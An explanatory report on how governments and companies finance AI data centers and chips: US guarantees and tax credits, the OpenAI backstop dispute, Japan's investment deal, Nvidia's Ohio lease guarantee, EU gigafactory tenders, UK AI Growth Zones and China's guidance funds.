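Private companies are to pay for the Portsmouth data centers, but they will borrow much of the money, and lenders want to know who will repay them if demand for AI falls short. A government can guarantee the loans or lend the money itself. It can also cut the cost of a project with a tax credit. Loans and guarantees cost taxpayers most when a project fails, while a tax credit costs them money even if the project succeeds.

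### What a guarantee costs

Suppose a government guarantees a $30 billion loan for a data center. The chance of default is 10%, and the lender would recover half the money by selling the site. The government's expected loss is 10% of $15 billion, or $1.5 billion. Because the guarantee reduces the lender's risk, the lender can charge less interest. One percentage point off the rate saves the borrower $300 million a year while the whole loan is outstanding, so after five years the borrower has saved as much as the government expects to lose. Unless the borrower pays a fee that covers the expected loss, the guarantee is a subsidy.

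In this example the government pays either nothing or $15 billion, and $1.5 billion is only the average. The average is a good guide for a guarantor with many unrelated loans, but AI data centers all depend on the same demand and could fail together. Ten such guarantees would cost $15 billion on average and $150 billion if all ten borrowers defaulted.

Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, the US budget records the present value of a loan or guarantee's estimated lifetime cost when the borrower receives the loan. For this guarantee, it would show about $1.5 billion, or somewhat less if a default was likely to come late. Congress normally has to provide that sum in advance, though some programs charge it to the borrower. If the estimate later rises, the law provides the extra money without a new vote. The method discounts future costs at the Treasury's own borrowing rates, so it leaves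 out the premium a private guarantor would charge for losses that tend to come when the whole economy is weak.

### Federal loans and the chip-factory tax credit

The Energy Department's loans help AI companies indirectly, by financing electricity. After the $1 billion loan for the Pennsylvania reactor in 2025, the department announced $17.5 billion in conditional loans on June 23, 2026, for new nuclear plants and the factories that make reactor components, according to Japan Herald's *US backs new nuclear reactors with $17.5 billion loan plan*. A power plant is safer collateral than a data center full of chips, because it lasts for decades and can sell electricity to other customers if AI companies need less than expected.

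The Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, the main federal tax credit for the AI supply chain, returns 35% of what a company invests in factories that make chips or chipmaking equipment (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In an October 27, 2025 letter from its chief global affairs officer, OpenAI asked the White House to work with Congress to extend the credit to AI data centers, AI servers and grid components such as transformers (Lehane, 2025).

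Stargate sites cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. If all of that spending qualified, the extended 35% credit would be worth about $13 billion per gigawatt, or $175 billion on the full $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners have promised. The credit would normally go to whoever owned the buildings and chips. OpenAI does not own them at most Stargate sites, so it would benefit mainly through lower rent.

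### The backstop dispute

Nine days after the letter, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She soon wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments (Tangermann, *No Bailouts*). David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that if one company failed, others would take its place. Hours later, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions (Tom's Hardware, 2025). On November 7, unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI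 Uproar*, 2025).

In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the White House whether it had discussed or planned any explicit or implicit backstop. She pointed out that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three times its revenue, and wrote that the company had asked for loan guarantees that could prop up its data centers.

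That last charge goes beyond what OpenAI's letter requested. Lehane had asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of products such as transformers, copper and electrical steel, but only for the tax credit for data centers. Altman's denial was therefore accurate about guarantees, but his company was still seeking a very large public subsidy for the same data centers.

In 2026, Japan's government became a major source of public credit for Stargate's power supply, and Nvidia, a private company, provided the guarantee that lenders wanted for OpenAI's largest campus.

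### The investment agreement with Japan

Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States as part of a trade deal that cut Trump's tariffs on Japanese goods to 15%. The two governments signed the terms on September 4, 2025, in what appears online as Japan's Cabinet Secretariat's *Memorandum of Understanding*. Each investment goes through the same steps:

1. An American committee, chaired by the commerce secretary, looks for projects in fields such as energy, chips and AI. It consults a second committee with members from both countries.
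2. The American committee recommends a project, and the US president decides whether to select it.
3. Japan has at least 45 business days to send the money, in dollars, to accounts that the Commerce Department names.
4. The United States sets up a separate company for the investment and manages it.
5. The two countries split the project's spare cash equally until each has received a set amount, which is roughly what it would take to repay Japan's money with interest over 20 years, or over the project's life if that is shorter. After that, the United States takes 90%.

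Japanese officials do not have an equal say in choosing projects under the memorandum, a question trade lawyers raised about a draft in *Have the Japanese turned investment lemons into investment project lemonade?* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2025). Japan can refuse to fund a project, but it then gives up the interest portion of its payouts until the United States has collected as much as Japan withheld, and the US president may also raise tariffs. In return for Japan's funding, American officials are to favor Japanese suppliers where they can, and intend to help projects find federal land, power and customers.

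The memorandum is not legally binding, and either country can end it with written notice. The tariff threat behind it has also weakened. According to the finance news service IFR, the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the country-by-country tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers were illegal. Trump replaced them with a 10% tariff on most imports.

### What the $33.3 billion for Ohio is

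That same month, the Trump administration announced the first three projects, worth $36 billion, according to BusinessWorld (2026). Most of the money, $33.3 billion, is for a 9.2 GW gas power plant at Portsmouth, which would be the largest in the country, according to Bloomberg's *Japan-Built Gas Plant Touted by Trump Would Be US's Largest* (2026). The other two projects are an oil export terminal in Texas and a synthetic diamond plant in Georgia.

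The Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), a state bank, put equity into an American company called Japan Invest 3. JBIC and private banks then lend to that company, and NEXI, a Japanese state insurer, insures the private banks' share. Japan Invest 3 invests the money in the power project. This investment is closer to equity than to a loan because its return depends on how much cash the plant produces. The US Treasury neither lends nor guarantees the money.

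Less than 6% of the total is backed by a signed loan. On April 17, 2026, JBIC agreed to lend about $630 million as part of a $1.885 billion package (JBIC, 2026). If JBIC kept lending a third of the money, its loans would reach $11 billion, more than the $9.4 billion of new commitments it made in the year to March 2025.

The formula for sharing cash determines who loses if demand is weak. Suppose Japan has paid in the full $33.3 billion at an interest rate of 5%, repayable over 20 years. In the first full year, Japan is due $1.665 billion of principal and the same amount of interest, for a total of $3.33 billion. The United States is also due $3.33 billion, although it has put in no cash. The table ignores taxes.

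| Plant's spare cash ($ billion) | To Japan | To the United States | Japan's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 6.66 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 8.00 | 3.46 | 4.54 | 0 |

With $4 billion of spare cash, the plant could cover everything due to Japan, but half the cash goes to the United States, so Japan falls short. Shortfalls carry over to later years. If the plant never earns enough, Japan's state bank and state insurer absorb most of the loss, while American taxpayers lose only a hoped-for profit. The risk is considerable because the plant is mainly meant to supply a single campus, and analysts saw more potential pitfalls than promise in it (Gearino, 2026, *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed*).

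JBIC used the same structure for a gas power loan in Pennsylvania, which it signed in August 2026. The loan is part of a $2.4 billion package in which the private lenders are the Tokyo branches of Citibank and JPMorgan Chase (JBIC (2026)). NEXI, a Japanese state insurer, also insures these lenders against losses.

### Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus

SB Energy must borrow to build the Portsmouth data centers, and its tenant, OpenAI, lacks the credit rating that lenders want for 20-year leases. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of the value of those leases, up to $105 billion. The guarantee covers the costs of buildings, power and transmission for the first 4.25 GW of computing equipment, but not the chips.

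Nvidia set out the terms in a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, the SEC (Nvidia (2026)), and in an earlier filing quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*. Several things must happen before it pays for a lost lease:

1. SB Energy finishes the building and meets the lease's conditions for putting it into service. Nvidia expects the first of nine phases in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028.
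2. OpenAI becomes insolvent or misses payments and doesn't catch up in the time allowed. Nvidia can make the missed payments itself to keep the lease alive, but it doesn't have to.
3. SB Energy has the right to end the lease and actually intends to do so.
4. SB Energy notifies Nvidia, which gets a period to check the claim while paying certain costs.
5. Nvidia chooses what happens next. It can take over the lease, have SB Energy look for a new tenant, have it put the building up for sale or let the lease end. It can also postpone the choice for up to a year if it keeps paying certain costs.
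6. If a new lease or a sale brings in less than the guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia pays the difference.

For example, if the guaranteed value of one lease were $6 billion and a new tenant's lease recovered $4 billion, Nvidia would owe $2 billion. SB Energy must also seek payment from the tenant's parent company, which has guaranteed the lease, and from any insurance for lost rent, and whatever it collects reduces the amount Nvidia owes. OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia for any payout, but The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* points out that a claim against an insolvent OpenAI would not be worth much. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

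In return for Nvidia's guarantee, the site will use the company's systems almost exclusively. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of equipment there could bring the company $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. A government that gave the same guarantee could also have set conditions, such as security standards or reserved computing time.

Nvidia can afford the guarantee for now. It earned $118 billion in the six months to July 2026, more than the entire cap. But its income depends on the same industry as OpenAI's, so if OpenAI went bankrupt, Nvidia's chip sales could be falling too. The State of AI argues that the key question is whether anyone would rent this particular site just after such a bankruptcy, when demand from other AI labs might also be weak.

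When reports in July put the possible guarantee at $250 billion, Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*). Critics call such deals circular because Nvidia is helping to finance demand for its own chips. Nvidia rejects the term, saying OpenAI will pay the rent. But OpenAI plans to pay partly with capital it raises from investors, so its ability to pay depends on their confidence as well as on its customers.

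### Implicit guarantees

Lenders may expect a government to rescue a company whose failure would do too much damage, even if the government has promised nothing. This expectation is called an implicit guarantee. As in the $30 billion example, lenders charge less and the company can take bigger risks, but the company pays no fee and the budget records no cost until the rescue. Warren suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the wider economy so that officials would have to rescue it.

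Sacks's view implies that investors alone should bear the loss. Bankruptcy would not destroy OpenAI's data centers or its models, and a competitor could buy or rent them cheaply. The country could keep most of its AI capacity while the shareholders lost everything and the lenders lost part of their money. This is a good argument about the failure of one company, but it is weaker if demand falls across the industry, because the likely buyers would also be in financial trouble.

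Lenders don't seem to be counting on the US government to rescue OpenAI. They declined to finance OpenAI's own data centers, and SB Energy would sign the Ohio leases only with Nvidia's guarantee. Such caution would make little sense if they thought the government already backed the company.

The risk to the wider financial system is a greater worry. The Bank of England has warned that borrowing for AI is adding to global financial risks. American regulators have made it easier to pass the risk on. According to Hong, SEC staff concluded in July that certain data center debt is exempt from a rule that requires sponsors of such deals to keep a share of the risk.

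Sacks's promise concerned AI companies, and no law holds this administration or a later one to it. In a severe crash, officials could let OpenAI fail and still spend public money rescuing the banks and insurers that had lent to the industry.

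## EU AI gigafactories and UK AI Growth Zones

A government can also help finance a data center by promising to be its customer. The European Union and its member states plan to do this at up to seven large sites, which they call AI gigafactories. Companies will build and own the sites, and the public buyers will commit in advance to buying computing time for five years. The United Kingdom designates AI Growth Zones, where developers get help with planning, grid connections and power prices, but it mostly does not help finance the data centers.

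### From InvestAI to the call for tenders

The European Commission announced its InvestAI program in February 2025. According to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*, the program aimed to mobilize €20 billion for up to five gigafactories. Under a later agreement with the Commission, the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, would help turn proposals into projects that could attract loans, and might lend money itself.

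The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) runs the program. The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers through EuroHPC, which already oversees 19 smaller "AI factories". Its founding law did not provide for anything as large as a gigafactory, so the Commission proposed an amendment in July 2025. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) lists several changes that national governments then made, including allowing one gigafactory to spread over several countries and tightening the limits on companies from outside the program. The final version, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), took effect in January 2026.

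EuroHPC JU had planned to invite bids in "February 2026 or later", and did so on July 30. It offers two sizes of contract, and its *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets out the terms. The chip counts are in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
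| Minimum power for computing, full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money, expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

These are small sites by American standards. All seven at their full minimum size would total 930 MW, slightly more than the 824 MW of computing equipment at Abilene. Bidders may build larger sites, but the EU will not pay more for them.

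EuroHPC JU has not yet chosen any winners. Bidding for the large sites closed on December 3, 2026. *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for medium sites to February 4, 2027, to give governments time to finish budgets and commit money. Under the regulation, they were supposed to make those commitments before the call opened. EuroHPC expected to choose the winners in early 2027, but it set that date when all bids were due in November, so the medium sites may take longer.

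One group of bidders consists of the Finnish network company Nokia, the Swedish telecom company Telia, the cloud companies Verda and Nscale, and the Estonian energy storage company Skeleton. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reported their plan in mid-November.

### Who pays for a €4 billion site

The regulation lets the EU pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure. One or more participating countries must at least match the EU's payment. The private consortium covers the rest and all the operating costs. The tender also leaves the consortium to pay for the building, general utilities and site preparation, so the 17% does not apply to the whole site.

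If a large site costs €4 billion, including €3 billion for computing infrastructure, the EU could pay up to 17% of the €3 billion, or €510 million.

| Payer | Legal shares, with the EU paying its maximum (€ million) | If public money stops after the first phase (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 510 | 200 |
| Participating countries | 510 | 200 |
| Consortium | 2,980 | 3,600 |
| Total | 4,000 | 4,000 |

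The last column matters because the EU has committed money only for the first phase. It has committed €1 billion across all seven sites, with at least as much again from national governments. A further €4 billion depends on the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget, which the member states and the European Parliament have yet to agree. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) contrasted the program's €30 billion headline with the roughly €1 billion that the EU had committed. If the later EU money never arrives, the consortium in this example would probably stop at the first phase rather than spend €3.6 billion of its own.

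The consortium must also initially raise the whole €4 billion itself. The regulation allowed EuroHPC either to pay part of the capital cost or to promise to buy computing time of equivalent value, and EuroHPC chose to buy computing time. Public payments start only after the site passes a technical audit and opens, and they continue for five years. In the example, the EU and the participating countries would together pay about €80 million a year for the first phase.

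This protects taxpayers if the consortium never finishes the site, but it makes the public money less useful to the consortium, which has to persuade lenders to lend against a future customer's promise. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public buyers as an "anchor customer" whose commitment should help attract more than €20 billion in private investment.

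A government that has pledged national funds for a site on its territory owes nothing if no site there wins, and it does not have to support a winning site in another country.

### How much computing the public gets

Buying computing time instead of contributing capital also reduces the share of the machines the public can use. Suppose the first phase of the same site has €1.2 billion of computing equipment, and the public spends €400 million on computing time. If the public had contributed that money as capital, it would have received a third of the computing time, because the regulation makes access proportional to each party's share of the capital. The consortium would still have paid for the electricity and staff.

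A customer's price has to cover those costs too. If the consortium needed to earn €2.4 billion from the equipment over five years to cover the building, power, staff, financing and profit, €400 million would buy only a sixth of the computing time at the average price. The actual share will depend on the bids. EuroHPC wants volume discounts and will score bidders partly on price. In the second phase, the price for a given amount of computing performance may not rise.

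At a large site, 60% of the public buyers' initial computing time is for managed platforms on which researchers and developers can build and train models, with direct access to the hardware if they need it. The other 40% is for ready-to-use services, such as existing models that a small business or government office can run without its own AI specialists. At a medium site, the split is even. The EU's share is free for public bodies, for small companies working on their own innovation, and for companies working on certain EU-funded research.

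The EU can also hold competitions to award free computing time to European projects that develop open frontier models. Those projects must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses, so the public would get a lasting benefit from the computing time. Companies that rent the rest of the site do not have to meet this condition.

Training a frontier model requires many chips working together for weeks or months, and the public buyers have only a weak claim to that kind of capacity. When they need a single large block of it for an exceptionally heavy job, the tender requires the consortium to provide it only "on a best-efforts basis". If a commercial customer is already using the machines, the buyers and the consortium will have to agree on a solution.

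### Ownership and security conditions

If the EU had contributed capital, EuroHPC would have owned its share of the computing equipment for at least five years. Because the EU is a customer instead, it owns none of the equipment. It can rely only on what the regulation and the contract specify, and the consortium controls everything else.

The company that leads each gigafactory consortium, known as the coordinator, must be based in the EU and controlled by EU owners. The site must be in the EU, and the staff who perform critical operations must work there. Operational data must stay in the EU and under the jurisdiction of a member state. EuroHPC wants to prevent American and other foreign authorities from applying their own laws to the facility.

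Each gigafactory will also have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the countries that helped pay for it. The consortium runs the site, but needs this body's approval for three kinds of decision:

- Agreements that give foreign users access, if they raise concerns about the EU's security, autonomy or strategic interests.
- Major changes of ownership, control or finance, or moving critical assets out of the EU.
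- A significant change in the site's strategic purpose.

The body will also monitor who uses the site, and the operator must submit a yearly audit report on the use of the EU's computing time. These rights are stronger than those the US government obtained at Abilene or has published for Portsmouth. They apply to the facility and its customers, but the regulation gives the body no specific power to inspect a model that a customer trains there or to stop its release. The tender's minimum requirements do not cover classified work.

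### Demand, power and American chips

The sovereignty rules have a large exception for customers. A consortium may rent capacity to the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers), such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These customers can run their part of the site themselves, and the services they sell from it do not have to meet the sovereignty conditions. The operator still has to screen the end users.

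*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, argues that this exception reveals a problem with demand. European customers may not need enough computing to fill the sites, so the companies that make the sites viable will probably include the American firms whose dominance the program is supposed to reduce. The paper also objects that building at this scale steers the EU's AI companies toward methods that require huge facilities, before anyone knows whether the companies will want them.

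EuroHPC has partly anticipated the first objection. Bidders must show evidence of demand, such as letters of intent or signed contracts, and explain how they will move from a few large customers to a wider European base. But a letter of intent is weak evidence, and an operator with debts to repay will find it hard to turn away a hyperscaler. KI Bundesverband (2026), Germany's AI industry association, had asked EuroHPC to exclude any consortium in which a non-European hyperscaler held a dominant position. Its members could gain from weaker foreign competition. The final rules require European control of the coordinator but allow hyperscalers as partners and customers.

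The chips will come mainly from the United States. The tender encourages but doesn't require bidders to introduce European chips by the second phase. It does require a European software system to be running within four years of opening. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to CDE Almería. Such letters would not override an American export restriction.

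Europe is unlikely to replace these suppliers soon. The EU aims to make 20% of the world's microchips by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) found that it was "highly unlikely" to reach this target. The report notes that the Commission's mandate and resources are limited, so the result depends largely on member states and private investors. It covers chip manufacturing and does not assess the gigafactories, but they also depend on national budgets and private money.

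Other critics question whether Europe should join the race at all. *The AI Gigafactory*, an essay in *Internet Policy Review*, uses Musk's Colossus in Memphis as a warning. His company built it in 122 days, which the essay attributes to lax regulation and a disregard for the environment and nearby residents. The comparison is only partly fair, since EuroHPC will score bids on energy efficiency and sustainability, and European projects remain subject to environmental law. But even an efficient gigafactory will compete with homes and factories for electricity.

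Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe", according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. This responds to the view that Europe can do without large data centers, but it doesn't address Open Future's worry about who will rent them.

### What a UK Growth Zone offers

The British government introduced AI Growth Zones in January 2025, seeking places that could supply at least 500 MW by 2030. To attract developers, it helps them with planning, though zone status does not grant planning permission. Projects in a zone can also get priority for grid connections, which are the main bottleneck in Britain, and the government has proposed letting developers build some high-voltage lines and substations themselves.

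In November 2025 the government also promised cheaper electricity from April 2027 in zones where extra demand would help the grid. The discount would be up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, and less in northern England. A data center in Scotland that drew a steady 100 MW would use 876,000 megawatt-hours a year and save about £21 million. The government reasons that Scottish wind farms often receive payments to shut down because the power lines to the south are full. A data center near the wind farms could use some of the electricity those lines can't carry and reduce the payments.

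The UK state gives up some revenue from electricity charges, as well as grid capacity that a factory or housing development might have used. In exchange, it hopes for investment, jobs and domestic computing capacity. Unlike the EU, it does not automatically receive computing time when a company builds in a zone.

The government named the first five zones within about a year:

- Culham, in Oxfordshire, is the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. The plan was to start with 100 MW and grow to 500 MW. Because the site is public land, the state can set conditions as a landlord, as the US Energy Department can at its own sites.
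- The North East zone includes Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, and Blyth, on the Northumberland coast. The government expected up to £30 billion of private investment there.
- North Wales has sites on Anglesey and in Gwynedd, an area with a long history of nuclear power.
- South Wales follows the M4 motorway and includes a former Ford engine plant at Bridgend.
- Lanarkshire, in Scotland, is led by the data center company DataVita, which also promised a community fund that could reach £543 million over 15 years.

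The investment figures are forecasts from when the government announced the zones, and they depend on companies that can change their plans, as has already happened in the North East.

### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025 with Nvidia and Nscale, a British AI cloud company. They planned to install up to 8,000 AI chips in the first quarter of 2026 and possibly 31,000 later, according to DIGIT. One of the sites was Cobalt Park. TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* reported that the quarter ended with little progress. The £31 billion in that headline refers to a wider set of technology investments in Britain that included Stargate UK.

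On April 9, 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing the project until "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The project appears to have been on hold since then. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI still planned to expand its London office.

OpenAI's explanation suggests that the benefits of a Growth Zone were too small or too late. The power discount was still a year away when the company paused the project, and the zone could not change the regulation OpenAI complained about, which included copyright law. But Bloomberg noted that OpenAI was also cutting ambitious spending plans before an expected stock market listing, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* suggested that wider uncertainties may have been behind the decision. OpenAI kept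 expanding in the United States, so Britain was a less attractive place to spend the money.

Another Nscale project, outside the five zones above, has faced the kind of grid delay that the zones are meant to remove. In October 2026 Microsoft confirmed that it had pulled out of the company's planned data center at Loughton, in Essex, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026) reports that the site's grid power had slipped to the 2030s, although Nscale said it remained committed. Priority for a grid connection could help such a project more than a discount on electricity it cannot yet get.

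### Which public has an enforceable claim

Stargate UK rested on a non-binding memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the government. OpenAI could therefore pause without breaching a contract, and the government had no right to computing time, compensation or a completed building. The government also had little money at stake, because a company receives the power discount only once it opens a data center. The larger loss is any grid capacity that sits idle while the government waits for OpenAI to decide whether to proceed.

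The EU will have a much stronger position once it signs contracts with the winning consortia, because it can then withhold payment if a site fails its audit, demand the computing time it has bought, and enforce the limits on ownership and foreign access. The regulation gives the EU's Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes about the hosting agreement. If a consortium went bankrupt, however, the public buyers would only be customers waiting for computing time, whereas a capital contribution would have made EuroHPC the owner of some of the machines.

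## China's government guidance funds

Chinese governments use guidance funds to put state money into industries they favor and draw in other investors. They tend to pay at the start and take shares in return, whereas the public buyers of a European gigafactory will pay only after the site opens and will own none of it. By the end of 2021 China had more than 1,800 guidance funds. State investors now hold shares in several of the private companies that train the country's most capable AI models.

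### How a fund works

Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, drew on hundreds of Chinese audits, policies and press reports for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A typical fund goes through these steps:

1. A ministry, province or city creates the fund, chooses the industry or region it will serve and sets a fundraising target. It commits part of the money from its own budget.
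2. The sponsor and the fund's manager seek the rest, usually 70% to 80% of the total, from state enterprises, banks and private investors. Officials call this money "social capital".
3. The manager, or general partner, chooses the investments and runs the fund. It may be a body the government set up, a state-owned investment company or a professional firm. The other investors are limited partners, who supply capital and share the gains or losses.
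4. The fund buys shares in companies, or puts money into smaller "sub-funds" that do. According to Caixin Global (2020), it usually buys too few shares to control a company.
5. Years later the fund sells its shares, ideally when the company lists on a stock exchange, and the partners divide the proceeds.

Suppose a city commits 1 billion yuan, about $140 million, to a guidance fund, and other investors add 3 billion. The fund puts all 4 billion into sub-funds, where further investors match it. The sub-funds then have 8 billion yuan to invest, so on paper each yuan from the city has drawn in seven more.

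Much of that could still be public money. If state enterprises and state banks supplied 2 billion yuan to the main fund and another 2 billion to the sub-funds, the state as a whole would have put in 5 billion and private investors 3 billion, so each yuan of state money would have attracted only 0.6 yuan of private money.

To attract investors, a sponsor may give up some of its own gains or absorb other investors' losses. The table shows what happens if the same 4 billion yuan fund buys shares directly and its manager keeps 20% of any profit, a common rate in private equity. It leaves out annual fees.

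| Outcome (billion yuan) | City, which put in 1 | Other investors, who put in 3 | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares sell for 6, equal terms | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Shares sell for 3, equal terms | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Shares sell for 3, city absorbs losses first | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the last row, the city has in effect guaranteed its partners' investment without charging a fee.

Officials lack the expertise to choose companies, so they are supposed to leave that to the fund's manager, but many do not. In 2019 the research firm Zero2IPO found that government finance or asset departments had final approval over investments at 29% of guidance funds and seats on the investment committee at 25%.

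### The Big Fund and the newer AI funds

The best-known guidance fund is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which the central government set up to build a domestic chip industry. It has had three phases, each a separate company with its own shareholders. The third was set up with US$47.5 billion, according to The Star's *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024).

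| Phase | Capital (billion yuan) | Main shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| I (2014) | 138.7 | Finance ministry 26%, China Development Bank's investment arm 23%, state tobacco company 14% |
| II (2019) | 204 | Finance ministry 11%, China Development Bank's investment arm 11% |
| III (2024) | 344 | Six state banks 33% in total, finance ministry 17%, China Development Bank's investment arm 10% |

The third phase of China's national integrated circuit fund, worth $47.5 billion, is slightly larger than the first two combined. TechNode (2024) counted 19 shareholders in it, and MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024) put the contribution from six banks at 114 billion yuan. None of the first phase's capital was private, according to a Chinese commentary that Luong and colleagues translated.

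In January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip export controls, Big Fund III set up a national AI industry fund with the Shanghai manager Guozhi Investment, according to The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025). The AI fund has 60.06 billion yuan and a 13-year term, and it can invest in computing power, algorithms, data and applications. Big Fund III is the only limited partner and supplied 60 billion yuan, according to Zhang (2025), so adding the two funds' sizes together counts that money twice.

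In March 2025 the head of the state planning agency, Zheng Shanjie, announced an even larger national venture capital guidance fund. *China announces a state-backed AI fund* (Nover) reported that officials expected it to bring in $138 billion. That target includes other investors' money. The fund started work in December 2025 through three regional funds and has a 20-year life, about twice as long as an ordinary venture fund's.

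### How much money arrived, and from whom

Guidance funds have raised far less than they planned. Luong and colleagues report that by early 2020, 1,741 funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, 43% of their combined target of 11 trillion. Using Zero2IPO's database of funds, Wei, Ang and Jia found in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* that only 26% of funds had reached their target size by 2021, and about a third had made at least one investment. Shortfalls were worse inland than on the coast.

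The exact figures are uncertain. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the database may miss some funds and investments, so the true share that had invested is probably higher. Rival databases also disagree. For June 2019, Zero2IPO counted 4 trillion yuan in place and ChinaVenture counted 2 trillion, according to The East is Read's *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China*. Both counts are far below the targets.

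Private investors supplied little of the money the funds did raise. In 2016 China's National Audit Office reviewed 235 funds in 16 provinces and reported that "only 15% of funds in place actually raised social capital". In four funds that Shandong province audited in 2018, 81% of contributions came directly from government or from provincial state enterprises. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors' share of the capital committed to Chinese private equity as a whole rose from just under 79% in 2021 to more than 90% in 2025.

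A former senior official quoted by Luong and colleagues said state companies like guidance funds because a manager who loses money in one was following government policy, while a manager who loses money in a private fund takes the blame. But the model depends on partners who question a fund's choices, and investors who don't fear losses have little reason to do so.

Local governments had their own motive for using guidance funds, which let them keep directing investment without adding openly to their debts after a reform of the Budget Law restricted the ways they had borrowed. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) compiles a dataset of all Chinese venture capital firms, funds and deals. It finds that government fundraising and investment have grown rapidly since 2014, with growth gradually overtaking that of private venture capital, and attributes the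 shift to the reform.

### Idle money, copied projects and corruption

In 2018 China's National Audit Office found that one in six of the provincial venture capital guidance funds it sampled had never invested any of their money. Requirements to invest locally made it harder for funds to find good companies. In the mid-2010s funds generally had to invest about 70% of their money locally, and in 2017 many still had to invest 50%.

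Provinces also copied one another. Many set up AI funds despite having few AI companies, and some managers stretched the eligibility rules to find investments. One city in central China had nearly ten funds for "strategic emerging industries". An unnamed financial official warned in 2016 that if every province invested in biotechnology, the industry would have excess capacity within three years. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) also identifies overcapacity and inefficient location of industry as costs of Chinese industrial policy in general.

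Shandong's auditors found nearly 2 billion yuan of guidance fund capital in loans and financial products, where it was never meant to go. In Dalian, 11 of the 15 projects backed by one sub-fund missed expectations, and eight were in court when the fund withdrew.

Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate, was the most prominent failure among the companies the Big Fund supported. Tsinghua University's holding company owned 51% of it but did not effectively control its chairman, Zhao Weiguo, whose own company owned the rest. Zhao borrowed heavily to buy chip designers and build memory factories, and in 2017 the Big Fund and the China Development Bank agreed to provide up to 150 billion yuan in financing. Unigroup defaulted on a 1.3 billion yuan bond in November 2020. It entered a court-supervised restructuring the next year, and new investors took it over in 2022. In May 2025 a court gave Zhao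 a suspended death sentence for corruption.

In July 2022, anti-corruption investigators announced cases against Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's president, and Lu Jun, the former head of Sino IC Capital, which managed its investments. Investigators soon named more people from the management company. Caixin Global (2024) linked the start of the fund's third phase to a reset after these investigations. A small group had been choosing which companies would receive billions of yuan, and the state shareholders it acted for had little reason to check its decisions.

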